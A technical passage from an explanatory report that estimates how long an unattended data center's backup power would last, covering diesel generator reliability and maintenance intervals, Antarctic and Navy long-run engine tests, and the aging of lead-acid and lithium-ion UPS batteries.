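Spare generators help a lot if engines fail independently. If each generator has a 73% chance of lasting two weeks and any one can carry the load, the chance that at least one lasts is about 93% with two generators (1 − 0.27²) and 98% with three.

Generators have to be able to replace one another when they fail. *Impact of Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability on Microgrids and Building-Tied Systems* (2021) compares generators that share a network with generators that each serve a single building. The shared network had at least a 93% chance of powering every building for two weeks, while the separate generators had at most a 20% chance. Even two generators per building were not reliable enough for an outage of several days. A data center has the same weakness if its generators can supply only their own data halls.

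At the 100-megawatt site, an MTTF of 1,100 hours gives each generator a 94% chance of starting and lasting the 48 hours the fuel allows. On average, about three of the 50 would fail, and the chance of failures outnumbering the ten spares is about one in 10,000. With the Hong Kong fleet's failure rates, the site would typically drop below 40 working generators after about 12 hours.

At lower loads, the spare engines can compensate even for very poor reliability. If the site draws 1 megawatt and runs its engines in turn, each on its own tank, an MTTF of 1,100 hours reduces the average run time only from 175 days to about 166, because few engines fail before they run out of fuel. With the Hong Kong figures, the average falls to about 93 days, because much of the fuel is left in the tanks of broken engines.

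As with failed starts, a shared fault in the controls or the fuel could cancel the benefit of spare generators. If there is a 1% chance that a single fault stops every engine, the site's chance of losing power is at least 1%, however many spares it has. That is about 100 times the risk from independent failures at full load. Connecting the generators also creates new shared risks, and the 2021 comparison mentions cyberattacks and faults in the site's own distribution network.

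Operators also usually rely on repairing failed generators. In the Army database, the average repair took 37 hours, including the wait for people and parts, but nearly all such data come from times when the grid was working. For a long outage, Marqusee and Stringer suggest assuming that a failed generator may stay off until the grid returns, noting that some emergency support contracts limit when technicians will come. That assumption is always right for an unattended site.

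### Oil, filters and coolant

Switzerland enrolls standby generators in a winter power reserve, so MG Power Engineering examined whether they could run for ten weeks, or 1,680 hours. It sent 20 questions to 15 specialist companies, but only five answered, too few for reliable statistics. It concluded that a run of several weeks is possible with planned maintenance stops and a supply of parts, fluids and trained staff. A standby generator cannot run for the whole ten weeks without stopping for maintenance.

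The first concern is oil, some of which burns in the cylinders, so the level falls even if nothing leaks. Generators above 500 kilowatts typically burn 0.3–0.8% as much oil as fuel. At the upper end, that is about 2 liters an hour, or 49 liters a day, for each megawatt. An engine at the 100-megawatt site would use roughly 80 to 210 liters of oil while burning its 26,000 liters of diesel.

An engine can use only the oil between its full and minimum marks, so one with a small reserve could run low on oil before its diesel ran out. The controls would then shut it down and might prevent it from restarting. MG Power Engineering considers automatic oil top-up essential for continuous running, partly because some engines must be stopped before anyone can add oil by hand. Automatic top-up may be worth installing at an unattended site even if the fuel lasts only two days.

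Topping up replaces lost oil but does not remove the soot, acids and fuel that build up in the rest. The usual guideline is a service every 500 hours, although the companies disagreed widely. One gave 250 hours with the lowest grade of oil and 1,500 with the best. The engine maker MTU also allows 1,500 hours, provided the engine has high-grade oil, low-sulfur fuel and a centrifuge that spins dirt out of the oil. One supplier said local experience supported another 200 hours. At a well-prepared site, an oil change takes 30 to 60 minutes with the engine stopped. A complete service can take from six hours to two days.

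Other parts have their own intervals. The table combines the Swiss figures with ManualsLib's *Maintenance schedule*, a manufacturer's service plan for one diesel engine. Intervals for larger engines may differ, but they are of a similar order of magnitude.

| Task | Interval in running hours | Likely result if nobody does it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the oil and oil filter | 250–1,500, usually about 500 | Faster wear, eventually bearing damage | MG Power Engineering |
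| Check the drive belts and radiator | 500 | Overheating | ManualsLib |
| Change the fuel filter | 1,000, but 250 with biodiesel blends | Loss of power, then a stop | ManualsLib; MG Power Engineering |
| Change the air filter | 1,000 | Loss of power and more soot | ManualsLib |
| Clean the exhaust particle filter, if fitted | About 1,000 | Blocked exhaust, then a stop | MG Power Engineering |
| Adjust the valves and check the turbocharger | 2,000 | Loss of power, possible engine damage | ManualsLib |

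The engine maker Perkins recommends changing fuel filters after only 50 hours when an engine first switches to diesel containing 20% biodiesel (FAME), because the biodiesel loosens old deposits.

How well the exhaust particle filter works also depends on the load. The filter collects soot, which burns to ash once the exhaust is hot enough. MG Power Engineering recommends a load above 70% to prevent excessive soot and says the filter cannot clean itself below 30%. Even at high load, the ash remains and someone has to remove it. An exhaust-system company estimated that the filter can run for 1,000 hours before this is necessary, while others suggested up to 3,000. Nobody has much experience with this because standby generators normally run for only a few hours a year.

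Engines that clean their exhaust with urea solution can run out of it as well as fuel. They use 6–7% as much solution as diesel, or about 1,600 to 1,800 liters for each 26,000-liter tank of diesel. An operator should find out in advance whether the controls would let the engine run without the solution.

The cooling system seems to be the weakest mechanical part. Three of the Swiss companies named the parts that needed the most attention, and eight of their 11 answers concerned cooling: hoses, pipes, pumps and rooftop radiators. The sample is tiny, but the answers fit the large difference between the Hong Kong fleet's starting and running failures. A weak hose or pump may survive a short test but fail once the engine has been hot for a day.

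This is one reason MG Power Engineering calls for daily inspections during a long run. The inspector checks fluid levels and pressures, looks for dirt and wear, and listens and smells for trouble. Sensors can measure levels and pressures, but they are less likely to detect a belt that has started to squeal. Staff may miss it too, because according to the study, the people who look after these generators are mostly electricians or heating installers who know nothing about combustion engines.

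A generator's power rating also limits its running time. Under the international standard ISO 8528, manufacturers expect a standby-rated generator to run for at most 200 hours, with an average load of no more than 70% over 24 hours. A separate data-center rating has no time limit. In the 100-megawatt example, each generator runs at 80% of its 2.5-megawatt rating, which would exceed the 70% limit if that were a standby rating. The engine would keep running past 200 hours, but it would wear faster than its manufacturer intended.

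### How many hours each engine has to run

These service intervals matter less than they seem to, because a site with 50 engines can divide the work among them. At full load, all 50 run at once for 48 hours. At 10 megawatts, five run at a time for 20 days, which is 2,400 engine-hours in total, or 48 hours each. At 1 megawatt, one engine runs at a time for 175 days, or about 84 hours each.

All these figures are well below 250 hours, the shortest oil-change interval. If the engines take turns and no fuel arrives, they run out of diesel before any is due for service. Random failures, low oil levels, neglected cooling systems and old fuel are therefore more likely to stop them than worn-out oil.

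If, however, one engine draws on a shared bulk tank and the controls never switch to another, that engine would need to run for about 4,200 hours at 1 megawatt, which is more than eight of the usual service intervals. The controls should therefore rotate the engines well before the first service is due, although each switch adds another start that could fail.

With unlimited diesel deliveries, 50 engines that could each run for 500 hours without service could supply a 1-megawatt load for almost three years by running one at a time, if none failed earlier. At full load, with all of them running at once, they would all be due for service after three weeks. The reserve of roughly 400 generators in the Swiss study would need an estimated 1,200 extra service visits in ten weeks. Service companies employ only enough people for the usual yearly visits, so they would have to expand drastically.

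### Small diesels in Antarctica

Some diesel systems run for months unattended. The University of New South Wales built PLATO, a robotic observatory that a Chinese expedition installed in January 2008 at Dome A, the highest point of the Antarctic plateau. Nobody can reach it for about 11 months of the year. *The PLATO Dome A site-testing observatory* (Lawrence, Ashley and colleagues, 2009) describes its power system, which has six single-cylinder diesel engines producing up to 1.8 kilowatts each, a 4,000-liter fuel tank, solar panels and batteries.

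The engines normally need service every 200 hours, and the designers had to extend this to about 2,000. Hengst, Luong-Van and colleagues (2009), in *A small, high-efficiency diesel generator for high-altitude use in Antarctica*, explain how they did it:

- Each group of three engines has a 60-liter external oil tank. A pump continuously feeds oil into each engine, and the excess flows back to the tank. Large filters clean it.
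- The engines run at 2,200 revolutions per minute, although they can run at 3,600. This reduces both wear and fuel consumption.
- The engines drive two different types of generator, so that one design flaw is less likely to disable them all.

*The PLATO Robotic Antarctic observatory design and development program* (Storey, Ashley and colleagues, 2012) reports that normally only one engine runs at a time. It recommends loading that engine to at least half its rated torque to avoid wet stacking and glazing, which leaves the cylinder walls too smooth to hold oil properly. Eleven months is about 8,000 hours, so six engines taking turns would each run roughly 1,300 hours, and less when the sun supplies part of the power.

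In its first year PLATO ran for 204 days without anyone on site. The engines stopped many times, which Lawrence and colleagues attribute to air in the fuel lines, but the software restarted them each time and the batteries supplied power while they were stopped. The team also changed the software by satellite as some engines wore out.

Then the whole system shut down. The suspected cause was water vapor from an exhaust leak, which froze in an air vent and made the engine module overheat. All six engines shared that module, so having six did not prevent the shutdown.

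PLATO ran continuously for 952 days, from a service visit in January 2009 to August 2011, but an expedition visited every summer to maintain it. *The PLATO observatory* (Ashley, Allen and colleagues, 2010) lists the minimum work on each visit as replacing all six engines, changing the oil and filling the fuel tank. The longest demonstrated interval without a mechanic was therefore about a year.

PLATO-F, a later version at another Antarctic site, has five engines and 6,000 liters of fuel. Its designers intended it to supply 1 kilowatt for two years with help from solar power. A similar replacement at Dome A was still running when *Astronomy from Dome A in Antarctica* (2020) appeared, but every visiting expedition had serviced it.

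PLATO shows that a large oil supply and running the engines in turn can extend the time between services tenfold, but this design is harder to copy at a data center. PLATO's oil tanks hold about 11 liters for each kilowatt of engine capacity. At that ratio, a 2.5-megawatt generator would need almost 28,000 liters of oil, more than its 26,000 liters of diesel. PLATO's engines are also air-cooled and have no turbochargers, while a megawatt engine typically has a turbocharger and a liquid cooling system, with the hoses and pumps that worried the Swiss companies.

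### Thirty days without a mechanic

Better evidence for large engines comes from the US Navy's work on uncrewed ships. Before the Navy could begin formal development of the large ones, Congress required it to show that an engine system could run for 720 hours, or 30 days. The Navy reports that the first to pass was a 1,550-kilowatt Caterpillar generator, tested on land in Virginia (U.S. Navy, 2023). After 100 hours of preliminary testing, the rules allowed no human intervention or maintenance.

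By the end of 2024, six teams had passed, according to U.S. Navy (2024). Their engines included a 2,300-kilowatt Caterpillar 3516, from the same family as the engine in the 100-megawatt example, and large models from Cummins and MTU. A modern megawatt diesel can therefore run untouched for a month, 15 times as long as a 48-hour fuel supply lasts.

It is less clear how likely this is. With an MTTF of 1,100 hours, the chance that six engines would all complete 720 hours at the first attempt is about 2%. Either these engines were more reliable than the average standby generator, or some teams needed more than one attempt. The Navy did not mention any failed attempts in its announcements. The last test period lasted from June 19 to September 5, 2024, more than twice the required 820 hours of running. Repeated attempts could explain the extra time, but so could setup or other delays.

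The teams also had good reason to prepare their engines carefully, and the preliminary runs gave them a chance to find early faults. The results therefore apply best to an outage that begins the day the staff leave. They are much less useful for predicting how long an engine will run after standing idle for five years, with old coolant, stiff hoses and fuel deposits in its filters.

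## Estimating the remaining life of lead-acid UPS batteries

If the UPS battery has failed, the servers lose power until the generators take over, even if every engine starts at the first attempt. For decades most UPS systems have used valve-regulated lead-acid (VRLA) batteries, although many newer ones use lithium-ion. VRLA batteries made up over 90% of the standby battery market, according to EPRI's *Valve-Regulated Lead Acid (VRLA) Battery Qualification Assessment* (2009). A VRLA battery ages even when unused and typically lasts about five years.

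### How a VRLA cell stays charged

A lead-acid cell has positive plates of lead dioxide and negative plates of lead, with sulfuric acid between them. As the cell discharges, both kinds of plate turn into lead sulfate and the acid becomes weaker. Charging reverses this. A lead-alloy grid inside each plate holds the active material in place and carries the current.

While a UPS battery is on standby, a charger applies a constant "float" voltage of about 2.25–2.30 volts per cell, slightly more than the cell's own voltage. The small resulting current makes up for self-discharge, but it also splits some of the water in the acid into hydrogen and oxygen. In an ordinary vented cell, these gases escape, so staff add water from time to time.

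In a VRLA cell, the oxygen travels from the positive plates to the negative ones, where it turns back into water. Most designs hold the acid in glass mats that are only 90–95% full, which leaves channels for the gas. Others use a gel with microscopic cracks. APC, a UPS manufacturer, says 95–99% of the gas recombines. The rest escapes through a pressure valve, and there is normally no way to replace the lost water.

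### How it wears out

The float current slowly corrodes the positive grids, which makes them expand, carry current less well and lose contact with the active material. The U.S. Air Force's *Valve-Regulated Lead-Acid Batteries for Stationary Applications* (1999), a maintenance guide, describes this corrosion as unavoidable and as the most common natural cause of failure in lead-acid batteries on float charge.

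The cell also dries out. Gas escapes through the valve, some water vapor passes through the plastic case, and the grid takes oxygen from the water as it corrodes. The Air Force guide cites a study in which a 10% loss of water could mean a 20% loss of capacity.

If the float voltage is too low, the negative plates gradually discharge. The lead sulfate on them then grows into large crystals that charging cannot easily dissolve, a process called sulfation. A VRLA cell is prone to this even at the correct voltage, because recombining the oxygen uses up most of the charge that would otherwise keep the negative plates full. In one study that EPRI describes, the negative plates discharged to 25% of their capacity.

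The most dramatic failure is thermal runaway. Recombination gives off heat, and a warmer cell draws more current at the same voltage. The extra current produces more gas, which recombines and gives off more heat. If the battery cannot shed the heat fast enough, the heat destroys it. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Storage Battery Maintenance and Principles* (2020), a manual for US hydroelectric plants, mentions batteries that burst into flames.

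A charger that lowers its voltage as the battery warms makes thermal runaway less likely. At an unattended site, a remote operator who saw the temperature rising could also switch off the charger, sacrificing the battery to protect the building.

### Why a "20-year" battery may last five

Design life is how long the manufacturer expects a battery to last under ideal conditions, and service life is how long it lasts in use. Both conventionally end when the battery can deliver only 80% of its rated capacity. An operator who wants five minutes of backup throughout the battery's life therefore has to buy 25% more capacity than a new battery would need to run for five minutes.

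A battery at 80% capacity still works. If it once carried the load for five minutes, it should now carry it for about four, and the generators may need only one minute to take over. But the U.S. Air Force warns that below 80% a battery deteriorates faster and is more likely to fail suddenly. The Bureau of Reclamation considers it unreliable in an emergency from that point on.

Service life can fall far short of design life. According to the Air Force guide, a major battery company tested four types of VRLA cell and concluded that absorbed-mat cells sold as 20-year products would last about 5 years at 25 °C.

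Manufacturers estimate design life by aging batteries quickly in hot rooms and calculating from the results how long the same batteries would last at normal temperatures. The calculation is valid only if batteries fail in the same way at both temperatures. Vaccaro, Landwehrle and Evans, in *Accelerated life testing does it satisfy VRLA user and designer needs*, explain that the hot tests missed failures of the negative plates, which users then discovered in the field.

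Batteries also age faster in real installations than under design conditions. UPS batteries often sit packed together in cabinets, where the heat from recombination cannot easily escape. Float voltages vary from cell to cell, so a charger set correctly for the whole string can overcharge some cells and undercharge others.

### How much heat shortens battery life

The usual rule is that a lead-acid battery's life halves for every 10 °C above its rated temperature:

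life at temperature *T* = life at rated temperature × 2^((rated temperature − *T*)/10)

The rule comes from the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of a chemical reaction is proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the energy needed to start the reaction, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. With an E of about 53 kilojoules per mole, a reaction runs twice as fast at 35 °C as at 25 °C. EPRI reports this doubling for corrosion and gas production. The Air Force and the Bureau of Reclamation use a slightly stricter rule, in which life halves for every 8.3 °C (15 °F) rise.

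The table applies both rules to batteries rated at 25 °C. The first column of results is for a design life of ten years, and the other two are for a more realistic service life of five.

| Battery temperature | 10-year design life, 10 °C rule | 5-year service life, 10 °C rule | 5-year service life, 8.3 °C rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 14 years | 7 years | 7.6 years |
| 25 °C | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
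| 35 °C | 5 years | 2.5 years | 2.2 years |

Some manufacturers rate their batteries at 20 °C instead. A battery rated for ten years at that temperature would last about seven years at 25 °C and three and a half at 35 °C, so checking the rated temperature is important.

The company whose 20-year cells lasted 5 years at 25 °C expected them to last about 3 years at 32 °C. The 10 °C rule gives 3.1 years and the stricter rule gives 2.8, so the company's estimate is consistent with both. The gain in battery life from cooler rooms is less certain, because EPRI says self-discharge of the negative plates is the most likely cause of failure at low temperatures.

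The same rule gives a rough estimate of remaining life. Suppose a battery with a five-year service life at 25 °C is two years old when the staff leave. It has about three years left at that temperature. If the cooling in the battery room fails and the cells settle at 35 °C, it has about a year and a half left.

### What happened in large fleets

Much of the published field data comes from the 1990s, when VRLA batteries performed far worse than advertised. The largest survey covered 741,510 cells, nearly all of them in telecommunications. Dunleavey and Farber De Anda's *Comparison of Valve-Regulated Lead-Acid Battery Monitoring Regimes with Cell Replacement Data* analyzes the survey's electric-utility data, including 138 batteries of 125 volts.

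| Sample | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 25,000 cells from nine manufacturers, 3–7 years old | 64% had failed (27–86%, depending on the manufacturer) | U.S. Air Force |
| Over 70,000 cells in Sweden and the United States, studied in 1995–1998 | Over 60% had failed | EPRI |
| About 35,000 cells at over 1,000 European installations | Batteries needed replacing after 5–8 years | U.S. Air Force |
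| 138 utility batteries with about 12,900 cells | About half had their first cell replaced within three years | Dunleavey and Farber De Anda |

The first two samples may overlap. In such studies, "failed" generally means that a cell fell below 80% of its capacity, so many of the failed cells could still have supplied some power.

EPRI found that manufacturers had significantly improved their designs by 2009 but had not fully eliminated several causes of failure. In 2020 the Bureau of Reclamation still gave a typical life of five years, with a range from 18 months to ten years. Five years is therefore a reasonable planning value for a battery kept near 25 °C, but individual batteries vary greatly. *Long term observations of VRLA batteries using conductance* describes a site with two five-year-old strings from the same manufacturer. One delivered 104% of its rated capacity and the other had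 failed badly.

In the utility survey, 91% of the 125-volt batteries whose owners measured only voltage had never had a cell replaced, compared with 4% of those whose owners also measured the cells' internal resistance. Measuring resistance does not harm a battery, so the owners who measured it most likely found weak cells that the others missed. A battery with no recorded faults may therefore not have been tested properly.

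### What the inspections involve

The standard reference on maintenance is IEEE 1188. The engineering association IEEE first published it in 1996 as *Recommended Practice for Maintenance, Testing, and Replacement of Valve-Regulated Lead-Acid (VRLA) Batteries*, and the current edition dates from 2025. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

The most informative test is to discharge the battery and measure how long it lasts. According to *Recommended battery tests and testing schedule for battery back-up systems*, a summary by the test-instrument maker Fluke, IEEE recommends doing this at least every two years or every 25% of the battery's expected service life, whichever is shorter. For a five-year battery, that means every 15 months. IEEE recommends testing yearly once the battery reaches 85% of its expected life or has lost more than 10% of its capacity.

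Bureau of Reclamation's *Maintenance Scheduling for Electrical Equipment* (2026) shows how much of the routine work sensors can take over:

| Task | Without sensors | With sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Look for leaking acid and damaged covers | Monthly | Monthly |
| Measure float voltage and check that current flows through the string | Quarterly | Automatic |
| Measure each cell's voltage, temperature and internal resistance | Quarterly | Automatic |
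| Measure the resistance of the connections | Yearly | Automatic |
| Inspect the battery and rack in detail | Yearly | Yearly |
| Test capacity by discharging | Yearly | Every two years |

Sensors work well when people act on the readings. Emerson, a UPS company, monitored more than 40,000 battery strings. Ratcliff's *Real World Results with VRLA Batteries in the UPS Environment* reports 100% availability over more than a billion hours. Analysts investigated any block whose resistance had risen 25% above its starting value, and technicians replaced the failing ones. Emerson sells this service, but Ratcliff stresses that it cannot work without in-person inspections. A technician can see a leaking seal, for example, long before the cell dries out enough to affect its resistance.

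At an unattended site, the same sensors would detect a failing block, but nobody would be there to replace it. The Air Force guide advises against using VRLA batteries in unmonitored places that seldom get maintenance.

### One bad cell in a string of 40 blocks

Ratcliff describes the typical UPS string as 40 blocks of 12 volts each. The blocks are connected in series, so the same current passes through all of them. Each block contains six cells, so the string has 240 cells.

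A cell that has lost some capacity shortens the run time, and one with an internal short circuit lowers the string's voltage by about 2 volts, but neither fault necessarily stops the string. A cell that fails open, meaning that its internal circuit breaks, does stop it, because current can no longer flow through the other 239 cells. Corrosion can cause this by breaking the strap that joins a cell's negative plates.

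The voltage across the whole string may not reveal the break, because the charger still maintains that voltage, but the float current falls to zero. A technician could then bypass the failed block, but the work requires training. The National Weather Service (2014) requires at least two qualified people for any work on its UPS batteries.

If a share *p* of blocks fails open each year and nobody replaces them, the chance that a string of 40 has failed after *n* years is:

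1 − (1 − *p*)^(40*n*)

The utility survey allows a rough estimate of *p*. If half of the 125-volt batteries, which averaged 93 cells each, needed their first cell replacement within three years, owners were replacing about 0.25% of cells a year, equivalent to about 1.5% of six-cell blocks. Not every replaced cell had failed open, so 1% is a cautious figure for *p*. The true rate could be well below that in a new battery.

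The table shows the results for three rates, including the chance that two parallel strings have both failed.

| Blocks failing open each year | One string, after 1 year | One string, after 5 years | Both of two strings, after 1 year | Both of two strings, after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8% | 33% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 1% | 33% | 87% | 11% | 75% |
| 3% | 70% | Over 99% | 50% | Over 99% |

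Even a low failure rate per block adds up over 40 blocks. The European data fit this pattern. Batteries at 110 volts or more, which have more cells in series, lasted about five years, while better batteries and those at lower voltages lasted up to eight.

Parallel strings help only if the ones still working can carry the load, so strings added to lengthen the run time are not necessarily spares. If one of two strings fails, the other must supply twice its normal current. A lead-acid battery delivers less total energy at a higher current, so if the pair lasted five minutes, one string alone may last well under two and a half. That could still be enough for a generator that starts promptly. If a UPS has four strings and needs at least three, the chance that too few are left after one year is 40% at the 1% rate, compared with a 33% chance of failure for a single string.

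As with the generators, the failures are not fully independent. A failing block disrupts the charging of its neighbors and shortens their lives, and parallel strings usually share a room, a charger and a delivery date. The failure rate rises with age, which the formula leaves out. If a site replaces its strings every five years, a fifth of them are overdue one year after the staff leave, and all of them are due or overdue after five, as with starter batteries on a 60-month schedule.

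A large site has many separate UPS units, so after one year some servers would probably lose power during the switch to generators while others kept running. The affected servers can restart once the generators are running, if the UPS lets power through without a working battery. In the 2025 outage in Columbus, engineers had to bypass the UPS first.

### What happens if the battery stays flat

While the generators run, the UPS can recharge the battery. When the fuel runs out, the battery carries the load for a few more minutes and then stays discharged until the grid returns. A good UPS disconnects the servers before the battery voltage falls too low, but its own electronics may keep drawing a little current unless a breaker isolates the battery.

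A normal discharge forms very fine crystals of lead sulfate, which charging easily turns back into active material. If the battery is left discharged, the crystals grow and harden. EC&M's *Why batteries fail prematurely* reports that this happens within days and that the lost capacity is permanent.

A deeply discharged cell can also suffer from hydration, in which the acid becomes so weak that lead compounds from the plates dissolve in it and settle on the separators. When the charger comes back on, this material causes short circuits between the plates. The U.S. Air Force describes the damage as permanent, and nobody can see it from outside because VRLA cases are opaque.

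The severity of the damage depends partly on how fast the battery drained. A five-minute discharge typically removes less than half the charge that the same battery would deliver over many hours, so some acid remains. If the operator has cut the load to make the fuel last longer, the battery drains more slowly and more completely. A battery left flat for a few days will probably recover most of its capacity, but after several weeks it is safer to assume it needs replacing.

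When grid power returns, the site can still run on it, but the next voltage dip may shut down the servers. A badly sulfated battery accepts little charge, so its voltage rises quickly and it can look full when it is nearly useless. Short-circuited cells are more dangerous because they raise the float voltage on the remaining cells and can contribute to thermal runaway.

A remote operator can avoid most of this by shutting down the servers and opening the battery's breaker while the battery is still full. A disconnected cell takes several months to over a year to discharge by itself, and manufacturers commonly allow about six months of storage at 25 °C before a recharge. The site gives up its last few minutes of run time, but it may still have a working battery when the grid comes back.

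## Estimating the remaining life of lithium-ion UPS batteries

Lithium-ion cells age more slowly than the VRLA cells they replace. For about ten years at 25 °C, the cells in a UPS should hold enough charge to carry the load until the generators take over. The electronics around them may fail sooner. Every lithium-ion battery needs a battery management system (BMS), which monitors the cells and disconnects them when a voltage or temperature leaves the safe range. A BMS fault can therefore take a healthy battery out of service.

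### How a cell ages while it waits

When a lithium-ion cell charges, lithium ions move through a liquid electrolyte into the graphite of the negative electrode. They move back when the cell discharges. Charged graphite also reacts slowly with the electrolyte, forming a thin solid film on the electrode. The film permanently traps lithium, so the cell loses capacity even when it isn't used. This loss is the main part of calendar aging. The cell's resistance usually rises too, so the battery's voltage drops further under a heavy load.

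The film slows its own growth because the reaction needs electrons from the graphite, and those electrons must pass through the film to reach the electrolyte. If the growth rate is inversely proportional to the film's thickness, the film thickens in proportion to the square root of time. *A four parameter model for the solid-electrolyte interphase to predict battery aging* (2021) derives this law from the movement of electrons and finds it fits measured capacity losses very well. Under the square-root law, a battery loses as much capacity in its first year as in the next three combined.

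Heat speeds up the reaction, and so does a high state of charge, because graphite holding more lithium reacts more readily with the electrolyte. A UPS battery spends nearly all its life almost full, which is close to the worst case. Schimpe, von Kuepach and colleagues (2018), in *Comprehensive Modeling of Temperature-Dependent Degradation Mechanisms in Lithium Iron Phosphate Batteries*, found that aging sped up in steps as charge rose. Cells aged at a nearly constant rate between 37.5% and 62.5% charge, and at a faster but also nearly constant rate between 87.5% and 100%.

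### The standard equation, worked for a full battery

A widely used equation for calendar aging comes from Naumann, Schimpe and colleagues, in *Analysis and modeling of calendar aging of a commercial LiFePO4/graphite cell*. They stored cells for 29 months at 17 combinations of temperature and charge, with three cells at each. The cells were lithium iron phosphate (LFP), named after the material of the positive electrode. Butt and Li (2026), in *Assessing Modeling Fidelity for Long-Term Battery Energy Storage Planning*, give the equation as:

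*Q* = *k*(T) × *k*(SOC) × √*t*

*k*(T) = 0.0012571 × e^(−(17,126/R) × (1/T − 1/298.15))

*k*(SOC) = 2.8575 × (SOC − 0.5)³ + 0.60225

*Q* is the percentage of the original capacity that the cell has lost, *t* is the time in seconds, *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *R* is the gas constant (8.314) and SOC is the state of charge, from 0 to 1.

For a full battery at 25 °C, *k*(T) is 0.0012571 and *k*(SOC) is 0.959. Five years is about 158 million seconds, and the square root of that is about 12,560. The loss over five years is therefore 0.0012571 × 0.959 × 12,560, or 15%. At 35 °C, *k*(T) is 25% higher.

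| Time at full charge | Capacity lost at 25 °C | Capacity lost at 35 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15% | 19% |
| 10 years | 21% | 27% |
| 15 years | 26% | 33% |

The battery falls to 80% of its original capacity after 8.7 years at 25 °C and 5.6 years at 35 °C. The 10 °C increase shortens its life by a little over a third, but would halve the life of a lead-acid battery.

The parameters that Schimpe and colleagues fitted to their own tests give losses within about one percentage point of these. This is limited confirmation, because the two teams overlap, both tested Sony LFP cells, and Schimpe's parameters rest on at most 234 days of data. Schimpe and colleagues limit their model to cells above 80% capacity because batteries often start to decline faster below that level, so the losses above 20% in the table are the least certain.

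The equation also gives the remaining life of a used battery. A battery that is three years old when the staff leave has about 5.7 years left at 25 °C before it falls to 80% capacity. If the battery room then warms to 35 °C, Butt and Li's method converts the past loss into time at the new temperature. The battery has lost 11.7% of its capacity, which would have taken 1.9 years at 35 °C. A new battery would reach 80% after 5.6 years at that temperature, so this one has about 3.7 years left.

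Keeping a battery at 80% charge slows its aging, but it is a poor choice for a battery the site depends on, because the battery starts with a fifth less energy. According to the equation, the lower charge doubles the time until capacity falls to 80%, but in Schimpe and colleagues' version it adds only about a quarter. Even by the equation, a battery that has always been full still holds 74% of its original energy after 15 years, compared with 65% for one kept at 80% charge. Lower charge makes more sense for spare strings that the site does not need immediately.

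### LFP and NMC

The two main chemistries in new lithium-ion UPS batteries are LFP and NMC, which has a positive electrode of nickel, manganese and cobalt oxides. Some older systems use manganese oxide or a blend. NMC stores more energy in the same space, while LFP tolerates more heat before it breaks down. All of these batteries normally have a graphite negative electrode, so the same film grows in each.

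The name of a battery's chemistry is little help in predicting how fast it ages. *Electrochemical Modeling of Calendar Capacity Loss of Nickel-Manganese-Cobalt (NMC)-Graphite Lithium Ion Batteries* (2021) calculates that a full NMC cell loses 6.4% of its capacity in ten months at 25 °C. The LFP equation gives 6.2% for the same period.

NMC cells of different designs can age at very different rates. Wong, Trewartha and colleagues (2026), in *The potential and viability of V2G for California BEV drivers*, simulated three battery designs using driving and charging data from 315 electric cars. Among drivers who charged daily, one NMC design lost 13.9% of its capacity on average, another lost 6.4%, and an LFP design lost 7.9%. Calendar aging typically caused 79% of the loss in the first NMC design, 59% in the second and 40% in the LFP design. Only calendar aging matters much for a UPS battery,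 because it seldom discharges. On these figures, the LFP design and the second NMC design would age at a similar rate on standby, and the first NMC design would age about three times as fast.

Simulations can also be very inaccurate when their parameters do not match the battery. In *Linking Calendar and Cycle Ageing in Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026), a simulated cell kept at 25 °C and full charge falls below 80% of its original capacity in five months, whereas the LFP equation predicts a loss of about 4% in that time. Operators should therefore ask the supplier for storage data on the exact cell model installed.

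### What happened to 232 stored cells

In the longest large study, *A decade of insights* (2025), Lam, Cui and colleagues stored 232 commercial cells of eight types from five manufacturers. They kept the cells at 24, 45, 60 or 85 °C and at half or full charge, and measured them at regular intervals.

| Chemistry | Cell types | Cells | Longest storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFP | 2 | 80 | 7.8 years |
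| NMC | 1 | 18 | 5.3 years |
| NCA (nickel, cobalt and aluminum) | 2 | 64 | 7.8 years |
| LCO (cobalt oxide) | 3 | 70 | 13.7 years |

Only LCO cells, a type common in phones, reached 13 years. The evidence for LFP covers less than eight years, and none of it comes from complete UPS batteries. The cells also sat disconnected between measurements, while a UPS keeps its battery topped up.

The plots that Lam and colleagues published for 24 °C show both LFP types still at roughly 80% capacity or better near the end of the study. The equation predicts about 81% for a full battery after 7.8 years. The LFP cells' resistance had risen by about 10–25% at most, which matters because a UPS empties its battery within minutes and needs a high current. Some cells of one NCA type lost more than half their capacity and more than doubled in resistance. Capacity and resistance did not change together consistently,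 so a capacity test alone may miss a battery that can no longer deliver enough power.

Cells of the same type also aged differently under the same conditions. In some groups, capacity varied by several percent between cells by the time the average loss reached 10%. Many aging tests cannot detect this variation because they use only one cell per condition. Schimpe and colleagues used a single cell for most conditions because earlier tests had shown little variation, and *Characterization, ageing and post-mortem dataset of commercial 58Ah prismatic NMC cells* (2026) has one cell for each of its five storage conditions.

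Variation in cell capacity matters more in a UPS than in a laboratory because the weakest cell limits the whole string. A 480-volt string of 3.2-volt LFP cells has 150 cells in series. If their capacities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the weakest cell will typically be about 5 points below the average. A string that averages 80% then performs more like one at 75%. The BMS can even out differences in charge between cells, but it cannot restore lost capacity.

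### Why short, hot tests mislead

Lithium-ion manufacturers, like lead-acid manufacturers, usually estimate battery life from short tests at high temperatures. Lam and colleagues tested this method on an NCA cell at half charge. From the results at 45 and 60 °C, they predicted that the cell would fall to 90% capacity after 128 weeks at 24 °C, but it took 231 weeks, almost two years longer.

That error was on the safe side, but others may not be. In *Long-Term Calendar Aging Across Commercial Lithium-Ion Cell Chemistries*, Cui, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used the same dataset to predict life at 24 °C from the hotter tests. Their two models had root-mean-square errors of about 251 and 265 weeks, or roughly five years. When they predicted life at 45 °C from results at 24 and 60 °C, the errors were only 18 and 39 weeks. The five-year figure is rough, because some of the 24 °C lifetimes used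 for comparison were themselves extrapolated from cells that had not yet fallen to 90%. But predicting aging outside the tested temperatures is clearly much harder than predicting it between them.

Predictions from room-temperature data take years to become accurate. Lam and colleagues fitted a curve to each cell's early losses and extended it to predict when the cell would fall to 90% capacity. They needed almost five years of data to predict that date within six months for 90% of the cells. For one LFP cell, the first predicted dates were more than two years too early, and later ones were four years too late.

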